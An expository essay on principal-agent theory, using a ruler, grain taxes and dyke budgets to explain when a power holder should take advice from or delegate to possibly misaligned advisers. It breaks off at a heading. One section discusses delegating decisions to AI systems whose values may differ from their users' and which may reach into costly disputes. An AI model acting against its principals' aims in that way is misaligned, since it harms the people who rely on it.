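# How a powerful agent should decide whether to share power with advisers

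## The power holder's problem and the concepts needed to analyse it

People who hold concentrated power, such as rulers, company owners and large donors, often have to decide matters that other people understand better. They can ask those people for advice or let them decide. Both are risky, because people who know more may also want something different, and the person in power usually cannot see what they want. Economists call the person with the right to decide the "principal" and the person with the knowledge the "agent". Political scientists study the same problem in the choice of ministers and officials. Here, a power holder is whoever has the right to decide and is considering sharing it. An adviser is someone who knows or can learn things that the power holder does not, and who may receive information, authority or both.

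A ruler must set next year's grain tax for a distant province. After a good harvest, the villages can bear a high tax that fills the treasury. After a bad one, the same tax starves them and may start a revolt. The ruler cannot observe the harvest from the capital, but a man at her court governed a district of the province for ten years and still has correspondents there. He has, or can get, the knowledge needed to set the tax well, although the right to set it is hers.

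### Competence, intentions and danger

The ruler does not know three things about this adviser, and they call for different remedies. One is the adviser's competence, meaning what he knows. He may receive careful reports from correspondents in every district, or he may be repeating gossip from the one town he visits.

Another is his intentions. An aligned adviser wants the same outcomes as the ruler, here a full treasury and a province that stays fed and quiet. A self-serving adviser would use information or authority in ways that serve his own ends but harm hers, for instance by keeping the tax low on his cousins' land while everyone else makes up the difference.

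Intentions also come in degrees, which economists measure as bias, the distance between the action an adviser prefers and the one the power holder would prefer with the same information. If both know that the harvest was good, and the ruler would set the tax at 20 per cent while the adviser would set it at 15, his bias is five points. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) defines bias in the usual way. If x is the leader's best action in the true circumstances, the adviser prefers x + b, where b is his bias, and each of them loses the square of the distance between the action the leader takes and the one he or she prefers. Bias is separate from ignorance, since the definition holds information fixed. It need not be secret either. The ruler may know exactly which fields the adviser's cousins own and still have to work out how far to believe him.

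The power holder must also consider danger, meaning what an adviser could do with power once he has it. This depends as much on which powers he is given as on who he is. An adviser who can set a grain tax can enrich his family, and if he also commands the garrison, he can hold the province against the ruler. Migrow and colleagues explicitly leave danger out of their analysis. Their leader weighs loyalty against competence but faces no threat to her own position. They contrast her with the dictators in Egorov and Sonin's 2011 study, who choose advisers under the threat of treason. In that study, a competent adviser makes the regime more stable but may also make rebellion more likely.

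From the capital, the ruler can't easily tell a misinformed adviser from a misaligned one. Suppose the adviser recommends a tax of 12 per cent and the harvest turns out to have been excellent. His correspondents may have misled him, or he may have misled the ruler. Better correspondents would solve the problem only if the adviser is aligned, because a misaligned adviser would still mislead the ruler however well informed he was.

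### What the ruler can do, and what she can undo

She has five options. Two of them involve delegation, which means giving an adviser the right to decide, in full or within limits.

- She can decide alone, using what she knows in the capital, perhaps the average of past harvests. This gives nothing away, and she can choose differently next year.
- She can ask for advice and then decide. She remains free to ignore the answer or to stop asking. The only thing she cannot take back is whatever her questions gave away.
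- She can give the adviser more information, such as the treasury accounts or the garrison reports, so that his advice fits her whole situation. This she cannot reverse. She can stop showing him new papers, and old ones lose value as they age, but he will not forget what he has read.
- She can delegate within limits. He may set the tax anywhere between 10 and 20 per cent, say, or for one year only. The right returns to her when the year ends. The grain he collected, or failed to collect, does not.
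- She can delegate fully, so that he sets the province's taxes as he sees fit. Whether she can reverse this depends on the terms, and on whether anyone in the province would still obey her if she tried.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes letting a subordinate decide from giving him the right to decide. A superior who lets a subordinate decide but can always overrule him has kept that right. She has given it away only if he holds it irrevocably, for example under a contract, a corporate charter, custom or law.

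A power holder can make a promise believable by giving up the power to overrule. She makes a commitment when she binds herself to keep a promise even if breaking it would later benefit her. For example, a donor commits to a charity by paying ten years of grants into a trust she cannot reopen, but not by telling it every spring that she means to renew its grant. If a ruler assures her adviser that she will respect his tax decisions but keeps the right to strike them down, he has good reason to doubt her when she dislikes the figure he sets.

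### How information and authority turn into each other

Giving an adviser information can lead to the adviser gaining authority, and the reverse is also true, so sharing information isn't necessarily harmless. Aghion and Tirole built a formal model of delegation on this point. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. Shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's largest decisions but limited control over the directors. The top executives may dominate the directors, and often rubber-stamp the projects that the divisions send up. A country's president controls only a small part of what the executive branch decides.

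The same can happen over the grain tax. Every year the adviser drafts the decree and the ruler signs it. She could change the number, but she has no grounds for choosing another, and a guess might be worse. She has the formal authority but he has the real authority, although nobody decided to give it to him.

Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, described this as an old worry of rulers. As officials' power came to rest on expert knowledge, he wrote, rulers looked for ways to use the officials' expertise "without having to abdicate in their favor". He thought rulers were unlikely to succeed, because a political master facing trained officials is a dilettante facing experts. In his account, an absolute monarch is in some ways the weakest master, because she depends entirely on officials for information, while a constitutional king can also learn from public criticism.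 Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but they failed because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber also points to councils of elders that at first only advised rulers. The councils stayed in place as rulers changed, and bodies such as the Roman Senate and the Venetian Council often ended up usurping actual power.

Advisers also gain information in a more ordinary way, by exercising the authority they are given. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1947) observes that officials learn things by holding office that nobody outside it knows, and that they build up their own store of documents. This knowledge adds to their technical training, and secrecy protects it. He thought that a trained permanent official was more likely, in the long run, to get his way than the cabinet minister nominally above him. A one-year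 grant of the tax office therefore has effects that outlast the year. The ruler gets the right back when the year ends, but by then the adviser has met every tax collector in the province and knows which of them cheat.

Weber did not believe that officials' knowledge always gives them power over a ruler. He pointed out that being indispensable does not by itself confer power, or slaves would have held power wherever the economy depended on their labour. A monarch can also replace an inconvenient official fairly easily when ambitious juniors are waiting for promotion, unless the official has his own fortune or following. Weber's cases are illustrations picked from several centuries, with no count of the rulers who stayed in control. They make it plausible that advisers can turn their advice into authority, but do not show how often this happens.

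### Talk, signals and screens

The ruler learns about the harvest, and about the adviser, mostly from what the adviser tells her. Cheap talk is advice that the speaker loses nothing by giving and that the listener cannot verify. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that it also does not bind the speaker.

Cheap talk can still convey information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the case of a firm that has two jobs to fill and a recruit, Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding job when it is low, the firm can simply ask her, because a lie would land her in a job she dislikes. But if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, a Sally of low ability may prefer it too. In the paper's figures, her payoff from the demanding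 job rises from 0 to 2, compared with 1 from the easy job. She will then claim high ability whatever the truth is, so the firm learns nothing by asking.

So when an adviser says "the harvest has failed," the ruler has to ask what he would gain if she believed him, because she cannot judge the claim by its wording or his manner. She can learn about the harvest from an adviser who wants the tax to fit it, but not from one who wants a low tax every year, since he would say the same thing every year.

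When an adviser's words can't show what kind of adviser he is, he may be able to show it by signalling, which means taking an action that is costly to him. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, sets out the standard example, the economist Michael Spence's account of education as a signal to employers. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see how much schooling he has. To isolate the point, Spence assumed that schooling adds nothing to productivity but takes less effort for more productive applicants. Suppose a diploma raises the wage by 10, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing 6 for a productive applicant and 12 for an unproductive one. The productive applicant gains 4 by studying and the unproductive one would lose 2, so only the productive one studies, and employers are right to treat the diploma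 as a sign of productivity. This works only because the effort differs. If it were equivalent to losing 6 for both applicants, both would get the diploma and employers could not use it to tell them apart.

The adviser could signal his honesty by pledging his own estate against the revenue he forecasts. He risks little if he knows his business and means to report honestly, but he expects to lose the estate if he plans to divert the grain. The signal is imperfect because an honest adviser with unreliable informants would also hesitate to make the pledge.

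In screening, the power holder, who lacks the information, moves first. She offers choices designed so that advisers with different intentions choose differently. Insurers do this with deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays himself. Suppose a policy with a deductible of 1,000 is 200 cheaper than one with full cover. A careful driver with a 10 per cent chance of an accident expects to pay 100 towards the deductible, so he takes the cheaper policy. A reckless driver with a 40 per cent chance expects to pay 400, so he buys full cover. The insurer can then tell them apart without being told how either drives. The power holder might likewise offer an adviser a choice between an office with wide powers and accounts open to inspection, and one with narrow powers and no accounts, and watch which he takes. The requests that advisers make unprompted, for papers or for an office, may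 sort them in a similar way.

Such attempts end in separating when different types of adviser act differently and so reveal their types, and in pooling when they act alike and can't be told apart. In the Academy's account of insurance, customers pool when they all buy the same policy and separate when high-risk and low-risk customers buy different ones. Education can also end in pooling. If employers don't treat a diploma as a sign of ability and pay everyone the average wage, nobody has a reason to earn one. A self-serving adviser wants to pool with the aligned ones as long as he gains more from being trusted than he loses by imitating them.

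### How much one observation should change the ruler's mind

Most acts separate the types only partly. They make one type somewhat more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Let ten men at court know the province. The ruler believes that six are aligned and four self-serving, without knowing which are which, and she picks one at random. Her probability that he is aligned is 60 per cent. Some weeks later he tells her, unasked, that his last harvest figure was wrong. She thinks that half of all aligned advisers would own up to such a mistake, and a quarter of self-serving ones. Of the ten men, then, three aligned and one self-serving would have owned up. Her adviser is one of those four, so the probability that he is aligned rises to three in four. As a formula:

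P(aligned, given that he owns up) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The same calculation is quicker in odds. She starts with odds of 6 to 4 that the adviser is aligned. An aligned adviser is twice as likely to make an admission as a self-serving one, so she doubles the first number to get 12 to 4, or 3 to 1. A second admission, if it were equally strong evidence and independent of the first, would raise the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

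Silence is also evidence. If he made the mistake and says nothing, he is one of the six who would have kept quiet, three aligned and three self-serving, so her probability that he is aligned falls to 50 per cent. She ends at 75 per cent four times in ten and at 50 per cent six times in ten, which averages to the 60 per cent she started with. She cannot expect any test to raise her trust on average.

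With complete separation, every aligned adviser owns up and no self-serving one does, so a single admission would prove that an adviser is aligned. With complete pooling, half of each type own up. Three aligned men and two self-serving ones would then come forward, and the ruler's estimate that a man who confesses is aligned would stay at 60 per cent. Her calculation depends on her guesses that half of the aligned advisers and a quarter of the self-serving ones own up, and the second rate can change. Once self-serving advisers notice that she rewards small confessions, more of them will confess to small things, and when half of them do, a confession will no longer help her tell the two types apart.

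## When handing over a decision beats taking advice

A ruler who knows exactly what her adviser wants can still have trouble using his advice. Suppose she must decide how much to spend on dykes along a river that he has watched for years. His brothers own the quarry that supplies the stone, so he would always spend 100,000 coins more than she would, and she knows this. If she asks him for a figure, she will learn only part of what he knows, so she may do better by letting him decide despite his bias.

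### Why a biased adviser's advice is vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser with a known bias can convey when the adviser can say anything without penalty. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, illustrated the model with a similar case, in which the adviser wants to spend a little more on a public project than the decision-maker does.

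Spending is measured in millions of coins. The right amount, t, is what the ruler would spend if she knew the river as well as her adviser does. She considers every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. The adviser knows t and prefers to spend t + b, where b is his bias, here 0.1. As before, each of them loses the square of the distance between the amount spent and the amount he or she prefers.

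If she believed every figure her adviser gave, he would say 500,000 coins whenever the river needed 400,000, and get exactly what he wanted. Since she knows his bias, she would learn to subtract 100,000, and he would then say 600,000. However she adjusts his figures, he gains by giving one slightly higher than the honest one, so she can't rely on a precise figure from him to learn what the river needs.

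A cruder vocabulary can. Suppose he says only "a little" or "a lot", and she takes "a little" to mean that t is below some cutoff c. She responds to each phrase with the average of the amounts it covers, which is c/2 for "a little" and (1 + c)/2 for "a lot". He will use the phrases honestly only if he has no preference between them when t is exactly c. His favourite amount at that point, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

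c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, or 300,000 coins. When the river needs less than that, he says "a little" and she spends 150,000. Otherwise he says "a lot" and she spends 650,000. When the river needs 250,000, he would like her to spend 350,000, which is closer to 150,000 than to 650,000, so he tells the truth. Neither can gain by behaving differently, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

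With more phrases, the same reasoning applies at every cutoff, and each range is 4b wider than the one below it. Here "a little" covers 300,000 coins and "a lot" covers 700,000. The adviser is more precise when he recommends small sums, because he wants to sell stone and so has less reason to understate the need for it. The widening also limits the number of ranges, since N of them fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At most seven fit when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, only one fits, and she learns nothing from his advice.

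Crawford and Sobel proved that essentially every equilibrium takes this form, under much weaker assumptions than equal likelihood and squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The ruler and her adviser won't necessarily end up with the vocabulary that has the most ranges. If she ignores him, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he speaks carelessly, she is right to ignore him. Sobel notes that communication can fail in this way even between people whose interests are identical. In the dyke example, both expect to do better with more ranges, so the comparison below assumes that they use as many as possible, which is the most favourable case for advice.

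With N ranges, the ruler's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is 0.031 at b = 0.1 and N = 2. If she decided without advice, she would spend 500,000 coins every time and her expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.083. She therefore benefits from the biased adviser's report even though it only distinguishes two ranges. The vagueness hurts him too. His expected loss is hers plus b², or about 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if he could commit to telling the truth.

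### Letting the adviser decide

If the ruler hands over the decision, her adviser spends t + b every time. She loses b², or 0.010 at b = 0.1, about a third of her loss when she takes advice. The adviser always spends 100,000 coins too much, but the spending rises and falls with what the river needs. When she takes advice, she spends the same 650,000 coins whether the river needs 300,000 or a million.

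In this example, delegation beats informative advice at every level of bias. With two or more ranges, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term in the formula for advice is at least b², the ruler's entire loss from delegating, and the first term adds to it. When b is 0.25 or more, advice is worthless, and the ruler has to compare b² with the 1/12 she loses by deciding alone. Delegating is better until b reaches about 0.289. For example, if the adviser's bias is 0.27, she should ignore his advice about the river but still let him set the budget.

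*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Delegating to an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would be worse than deciding alone, for example, if the ruler already knew that the river needed between 400,000 and 600,000 coins. Her average loss from deciding alone would be only 0.0033, and delegating would triple it.

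Delegation works only if she leaves his decision alone. Once he has ordered 500,000 coins of work, she can infer that the river needed 400,000, and she would like to cut the order. If he expects her to cut it, he will order more, and his orders become another form of cheap talk. Dessein found that keeping even a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

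Dessein also found cases in which the principal does best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.3, so that his advice to the ruler is worthless and full delegation would give her an expected loss of 0.090, more than if she decided alone. If she instead appoints a minister with a bias of 0.15 and lets him decide after talking to the adviser, her expected loss falls to 0.066. The minister overspends, but his bias is close enough to the adviser's for "a little" and "a lot" to be informative, so he learns things that she would not. If the adviser's bias is 0.1, a minister halfway between her and the adviser would leave her worse off than full delegation, with an expected loss of 0.018 rather than 0.010.

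### Capping what he may spend

The ruler can also hand over the decision within limits. The economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of such limits in the late 1970s, asking which actions a principal should let a biased agent choose from.

For an adviser who always wants to spend more, the natural limit is a cap. The best place for it follows from what the ruler can infer when he reaches it. With a cap at k, he spends t + b while that is below k, and k itself whenever t is above k − b. If he hits the cap, then, she knows only that t lies between k − b and 1, and on average it is halfway between them. The best cap equals that average:

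k = ½ × [(k − b) + 1], which gives k = 1 − b

At b = 0.1, he may spend up to 900,000 coins. When t is below 1 − 2b, the cap doesn't bind, and she loses b² as before. Above that, he spends too much at the lower values of t and too little when the river is at its worst, but he is never off by more than b. Her expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0087, slightly less than the 0.010 from full delegation.

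The table gives the ruler's expected loss for four levels of bias.

| Bias b | Deciding alone | Taking advice | Full delegation | Delegation capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but capped delegation is still much better. It remains better until the bias reaches 0.5, where the cap has fallen to 500,000 coins, the amount she would have spent without him. So a ruler may gain from letting an adviser decide within limits even when he is too biased to trust with the whole decision. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on squared losses and constant bias found that the best rule, for a broad class of beliefs about the state,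 is to permit any action within an interval, even when the principal may use lotteries.

### What the dyke example leaves out

This example has only one adviser, who knows the right amount exactly and learned it without effort. His bias is the same in every state, and the ruler knows its size. She can keep a promise not to interfere. He can do nothing with the budget except overspend it, so he poses no danger to her. The problem would be harder if she didn't know his intentions, because his bias might be 0.1 or 3.

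Changing how the adviser and ruler communicate can make advice more useful. If the adviser can prove what he says, for instance with dated flood marks that nobody can forge, he may stop being vague. Sobel describes how this works for a speaker who always wants the listener to choose a higher action. If the river needs the full million, the adviser shows the marks that prove it. The ruler then takes silence to mean that the river needs less, so an adviser who could prove 900,000 shows his marks too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower amount. The argument holds only if the adviser cannot lie and the ruler knows he has evidence.

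An adviser's comparisons can also be credible when the amounts he states are not. Sobel cites work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on decisions with several parts. An adviser who wants too much spent on each of two rivers cannot credibly say exactly how much either needs, but he may be believed when he says the northern one needs more. His brothers would like extra orders from both rivers, and in a comparison, exaggerating one river's need means understating the other's.

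The case for delegation also weakens when the decision is yes or no. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a principal who sees a prediction and can act on it or pass the decision to someone with further private information and different preferences. Xu's example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest-scoring reports go straight to investigation, and a social worker decides whether to investigate the rest. Xu assumes that the worker investigates too rarely because investigating takes effort.

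Xu shows that delegating strictly helps the principal only if she would make the same choice as the agent after seeing his information. Suppose the principal is an agency that would investigate whenever the chance of harm exceeds 30 per cent, and the agent is a worker who would investigate only when it exceeds 50. The score gives a case a 40 per cent chance of harm. If the worker's own knowledge moves that estimate to either 10 or 70 per cent, he drops the cases at 10 and investigates those at 70, as the agency would. If his knowledge moves it to either 35 or 60 per cent, he drops the cases at 35, which the agency would have investigated, so the agency should decide for itself.

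A better-informed agent can even make the principal worse off. Suppose a case starts at 60 per cent. A worker who can only tell cases at 55 per cent from cases at 65 investigates them all, as the agency would. A worker who can tell 40 from 80 drops the cases at 40, which the agency would want investigated. The agency gains only if the worker knows enough to identify cases that it would drop too, for example by telling 25 from 95. This problem doesn't arise in the dyke example, because the adviser's information is always perfect.

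When Xu's condition holds, the agency would follow the worker's recommendations even if he had no authority to decide, so giving him that authority adds little. The ruler gains from delegating the decision about the dykes because she could otherwise choose among thousands of amounts. That would let her adjust her adviser's figures slightly, which would undermine his reasons for giving them honestly.

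### When the adviser has to find out first

Most advisers have to investigate before they know the answer, for example by reading the records and inspecting the riverbank, and they will do less of this if someone may overrule them afterwards. Aghion and Tirole include this effect in their model of formal and real authority.

A power holder and an adviser face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. The power holder's best project is worth B to her, and the adviser's best project is worth v to him. She gets a share α of B on average if his best project goes ahead, and he gets a share β of v if hers does. The two shares measure how far their interests agree. She learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and he does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.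 Anyone who doesn't learn what the projects are worth would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite when she knows the answer and otherwise approves his proposal, if he has one. Leaving aside the cost of effort, their expected payoffs are:

- Hers: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- His: Eβv + (1 − E)ev

If she gives the right away irrevocably, he picks his own favourite when he knows the answer. When only she knows, he accepts her suggestion, because it is better for him than nothing. The payoffs become:

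- Hers: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- His: ev + (1 − e)Eβv

Delegation makes the adviser work harder because what he learns affects the decision more often. While she keeps the right to decide, learning the answer helps him only if she has not learned it herself, so a small increase in e is worth (1 − E)v to him. Once he holds that right, the same increase is worth (1 − βE)v. The disadvantage for her is that his favourite now goes ahead even when she knows of something better. She also has less reason to investigate, so she loses some real authority along with the formal authority.

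Suppose the power holder's favourite project is worth 100 to her (B) and her agent's favourite is worth 100 to him (v). She knows the answer half the time whether or not she delegates (E = 0.5), his effort costs him 50e², and her favourite gives him only a fifth of what his own would (β = 0.2). He works until e = 0.5 if she keeps the right to decide, and until e = 0.9 if she gives it to him. If his favourite is worth 90 to her (α = 0.9), she expects 72.5 by keeping the right and 86 by giving it away. If his favourite is worth only 50 to her (α = 0.5), she expects 62.5 by keeping the right and 50 by giving it away, so she should keep it. His extra effort gains her nothing in the second case because his favourite is worth no more to her than her own even chance of finding a project worth 100. Aghion and Tirole show that once E is at least as large as α, a power holder who has delegated gains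 nothing from what her agent learns, so she might as well have kept the right. For the same reason, they expect companies to hold on to decisions in areas they already know well.

Authority also affects what the adviser will tell her. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he can share information that would make her own investigation easier, such as which projects deserve a closer look. An adviser who holds the right to decide always gains from sharing this information, because her research helps him when his own fails. A subordinate may be overruled once she is well informed, so he shares it only if β is greater than e, meaning that what he would get from her favourite project outweighs the influence he would lose. The less their interests agree, the more a ruler who keeps all the authority can expect her adviser to withhold information that would help her check his work.

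A power holder who is too busy to investigate everything may therefore do better than one with time to spare, because her advisers expect her to overrule them less often. But she also approves more bad projects, so she may end up better or worse off overall. She can get some of the same benefit by letting an adviser start work without approval while keeping a power to stop it later that is hard to use. This protects the adviser from routine interference but not from the consequences of a disaster. Aghion and Tirole give impeachment as an example of this kind of delegation.

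Aghion and Tirole compare these predictions with what companies commonly do. Head offices tend to delegate manufacturing and purchasing but keep control of long-term investment and bargaining with unions, where a division manager's favourite choice may damage the rest of the firm. They find the match encouraging but say only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

### Deferring on every decision

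An adviser may share a power holder's values and differ from her only in what he believes. In 2021 the philosopher Kevin Dorst and his co-authors proved that she should be willing to let such an adviser make any decision if and only if she has what they call total trust in him. This means that, for every quantity and every size, if she learned that he expects the quantity to be at least that size, she would expect that too.

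*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the condition holds. The world is in one of two states, and the principal considers them equally likely. The agent gives 80 per cent probability to the first state when it is the true one, and 90 per cent to the second when that is true. The principal can choose between two bets. One wins 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. She expects 0 from either bet, but she expects 1 from letting the agent choose, because he always picks the winning one. He is unsure which state is true, but his beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

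Ordinary overconfidence is enough to rule out total trust. Suppose an aligned adviser says he is 90 per cent sure of a flood, and the ruler knows from experience that a flood follows 70 per cent of the time when he says this. Evacuating the valley would save 100 if the flood came. If evacuation costs 50, both would order it, and she loses nothing by deferring to him. If it costs 80, he would still order it, at an expected loss of 10. So she can let him handle the cheap evacuations but not all of them.

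Herrmann and colleagues use the theorem to ask when people should delegate decisions to AI systems, whose values may differ from their users'. They prove that a principal willing to delegate every decision must expect that, once she learned what the agent believes and wants, she would prefer one act to another only if the agent did too. They conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment, so full automation may be inadvisable even with very capable systems.

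To delegate particular kinds of decision, the principal needs only to expect a better result on average over the problems likely to come up, so an agent's skill can make up for a difference in aims. Herrmann and colleagues add another factor, which they call reach, the range of actions and problems open to an agent. Suppose an AI system negotiating supply contracts secures 60 on each for its owner, where a perfectly loyal employee would secure 100, but concludes twenty contracts in the time the employee needs for one. In that time, the owner gets 1,200 from the system, compared with 100 from the employee. Reach can also count against delegation, because a system that negotiates that fast may get its owner into high-stakes disputes that the employee would never have started.

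The calculation is only as accurate as the principal's estimate of which problems will come up, and delegating changes which ones do. The estimate is easier for a principal who delegates contracts under 10,000 than for one who delegates all purchasing, because the first can list most of what might go wrong. The calculation also assumes that both sides consistently maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built from neural networks may not do so, but argue that this would make broad delegation harder to justify.

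### When the ruler cannot say what is likely

The cap on dyke spending depended on the ruler's belief that every amount between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A company entering a new market, or a ruler with a newly acquired province, may have no sound basis for such a belief. In their paper, He and colleagues look for the rule that minimizes the principal's loss in the worst possible state.

The cap no longer helps, because although it lowers the ruler's average loss by restraining the adviser when the river is at its worst, he still overspends by the full b in other years. If the rule has to be fixed in advance and b is at most 0.5, her best option is to let the adviser decide freely, which guarantees a loss of no more than b². If b is larger, she should always spend 500,000 coins and accept that she may be wrong by as much as 500,000.

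The principal can do better by leaving some of the rule to chance. In an example from He and colleagues, the bias is 0.5 and the best fixed rule allows a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose she instead sets spending at 0.25 with probability one third, and lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability two thirds. Setting spending at 0.25 limits her loss when little is needed, and giving the agent discretion limits it when a lot is needed. The worst expected loss over all states falls to 3/16, or about 0.19.

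The best rule they found always allows a low default amount and never allows the amounts just above it. Above that gap, the agent sometimes gets a range to choose from, with a randomly set floor and ceiling. The gap prevents an agent who always wants a little more from moving up slightly in every state. He gains by leaving the default only when he wants a lot more. A dean might use a similar arrangement by letting a department offer most candidates a standard salary, or an exceptional candidate a much higher one, but nothing in between.

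The gain from using a lottery depends heavily on the adviser's bias, b. The formula for the default is a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)), and the worst-case loss is its square. At b = 0.5 the loss is about 0.167, a third less than under the best fixed rule. At b = 0.3 it is 0.081, compared with 0.090 under the best fixed rule, and at b = 0.1 the difference is too small to matter. A ruler with a mildly biased adviser may as well let him decide without a lottery. She may also find a lottery hard to stick to, because after an unlucky draw she would want to draw again.

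The rule also helps when the power holder doesn't know exactly how biased her adviser is. If she knows only the largest bias he could have, the rule designed for that bias still gives the best guarantee. But she must be sure of that upper limit and of the direction of his bias.

### Why people keep authority anyway

In these models, a power holder cares only about results. But experiments suggest that many people will accept worse results so they can decide for themselves.

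In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a laboratory game for two players. One player had the right to choose a project and could keep that right or give it to the other. Both could then pay for a better chance of learning what the projects were worth, but the player without the right could only recommend one. Players tended to keep the right even when giving it away would have earned them more. Those who held it also spent more on learning than would have maximised their earnings, while many of those without it spent too little. A power holder who won't delegate may therefore lose more of her adviser's effort than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

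People who keep the right to decide in such a game might just be cautious, or suspect that the other player won't try hard. Björn Bartling, with Fehr and Herz, designed an experiment to rule out these explanations, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Each participant in charge chose how much effort to make if she kept the decision, and stated the lowest effort from her partner at which she would hand it over. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option is then a lottery with known chances and prizes for both players.

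Later, participants put a cash value on the same lotteries, with no decision right attached. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued both lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the lottery they could have had by delegating about 17 per cent more than the one they could have had by keeping the decision. They had required delegation to pay that much more before they would give up the decision, and the researchers take the difference as the value of the right itself. A large majority of participants placed a positive value on the right.

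David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found something similar with a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants chose whether to bet money on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right. By those estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time to earn the most, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. Overconfidence can't explain this, since the comparison uses the participants' own estimates.

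These laboratory games were played for modest sums, so they do not show how much a minister or a founder would give up to keep an office. People who seek such positions may also value control more than the average participant does. In the dyke example, a ruler whose adviser has a bias of 0.1 loses 0.031 if she takes advice and decides herself, and 0.0087 if she lets him decide under a cap. If she values deciding at more than the difference, about 0.022, she will keep the decision, though she may well give caution about the quarry as her reason.

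*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2022) models an organisation in which everyone enjoys making decisions and nobody can write an enforceable contract about who decides what. Subordinates make biased decisions, which is a reason to put more managers above them, but managers who know too little may refuse to delegate, which is a reason to have fewer. This hoarding of decisions is worst at the top. Someone designing such an organisation can respond by making it smaller, removing middle managers or splitting off units so that they no longer answer to a head office. A ruler usually has no one above her who could do the same.

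## What a request for information or for authority reveals

A ruler who cannot tell whether her adviser is aligned may learn from what he asks for. An adviser who wants her decisions to turn out well needs to understand her situation, so he will tend to ask for records and explanations. One who wants power for his own ends will tend to ask for an office or a budget. If so, the ruler could inform the advisers who ask to know more and refuse those who ask for power.

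This rule, the request screen, has no recognised author, but both halves are very old. Economists' work on screening and signalling can be used to check when the rule works.

### Old versions of the rule

In the First Book of Kings, God invites Solomon to ask for whatever he wants. In the translation published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, Solomon asks for "a listening heart" to judge his people and to tell good from evil. God is pleased that Solomon did not ask for riches, a long life or the lives of his enemies. He grants the request and adds riches and glory.

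A human ruler could use this method only until people heard about it. After that, every petitioner would ask for wisdom, whatever he really wanted, because he would know that riches came with it.

The other half of the rule appears in a report about Muhammad. His companion Abu Musa went to see him with two cousins, who each asked to govern some of the lands under his authority. In the version in Abu Amina Elias' *Hadith on Imamate* (2011), Muhammad answered that he appointed nobody who asked for this work or was eager for it. Commentators disagree about the reason. Sunnah.global explains that a person who seeks authority may want it for himself rather than for reform, which is the inference behind the request screen. The medieval scholar al-Nawawi, whom Abu Amina Elias quotes, reasoned that God does not help a man in an office he asked for, and that a man without this help is unqualified.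 On al-Nawawi's account, the cousins could have been the wrong choice even if their intentions were excellent.

Yet the Qur'an also describes an adviser who asks for authority and deserves it. Joseph asks the king of Egypt to put him in charge of the storehouses, and says that he will guard them with full knowledge. In Ibn Kathir's commentary, the king had already learned that Joseph was innocent of the charge against him, spoken with him and declared him fully trusted. The commentary in Quran.is' *Surah Yusuf (Joseph — يوسف) (Ayah 55)* allows people to seek office if they want to serve others and do not love recognition, power or wealth. A ruler can apply that exception only if she already knows their motives. The king had other evidence of Joseph's character, so he did not need to infer it from the request.

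### What has to differ between the two kinds of adviser

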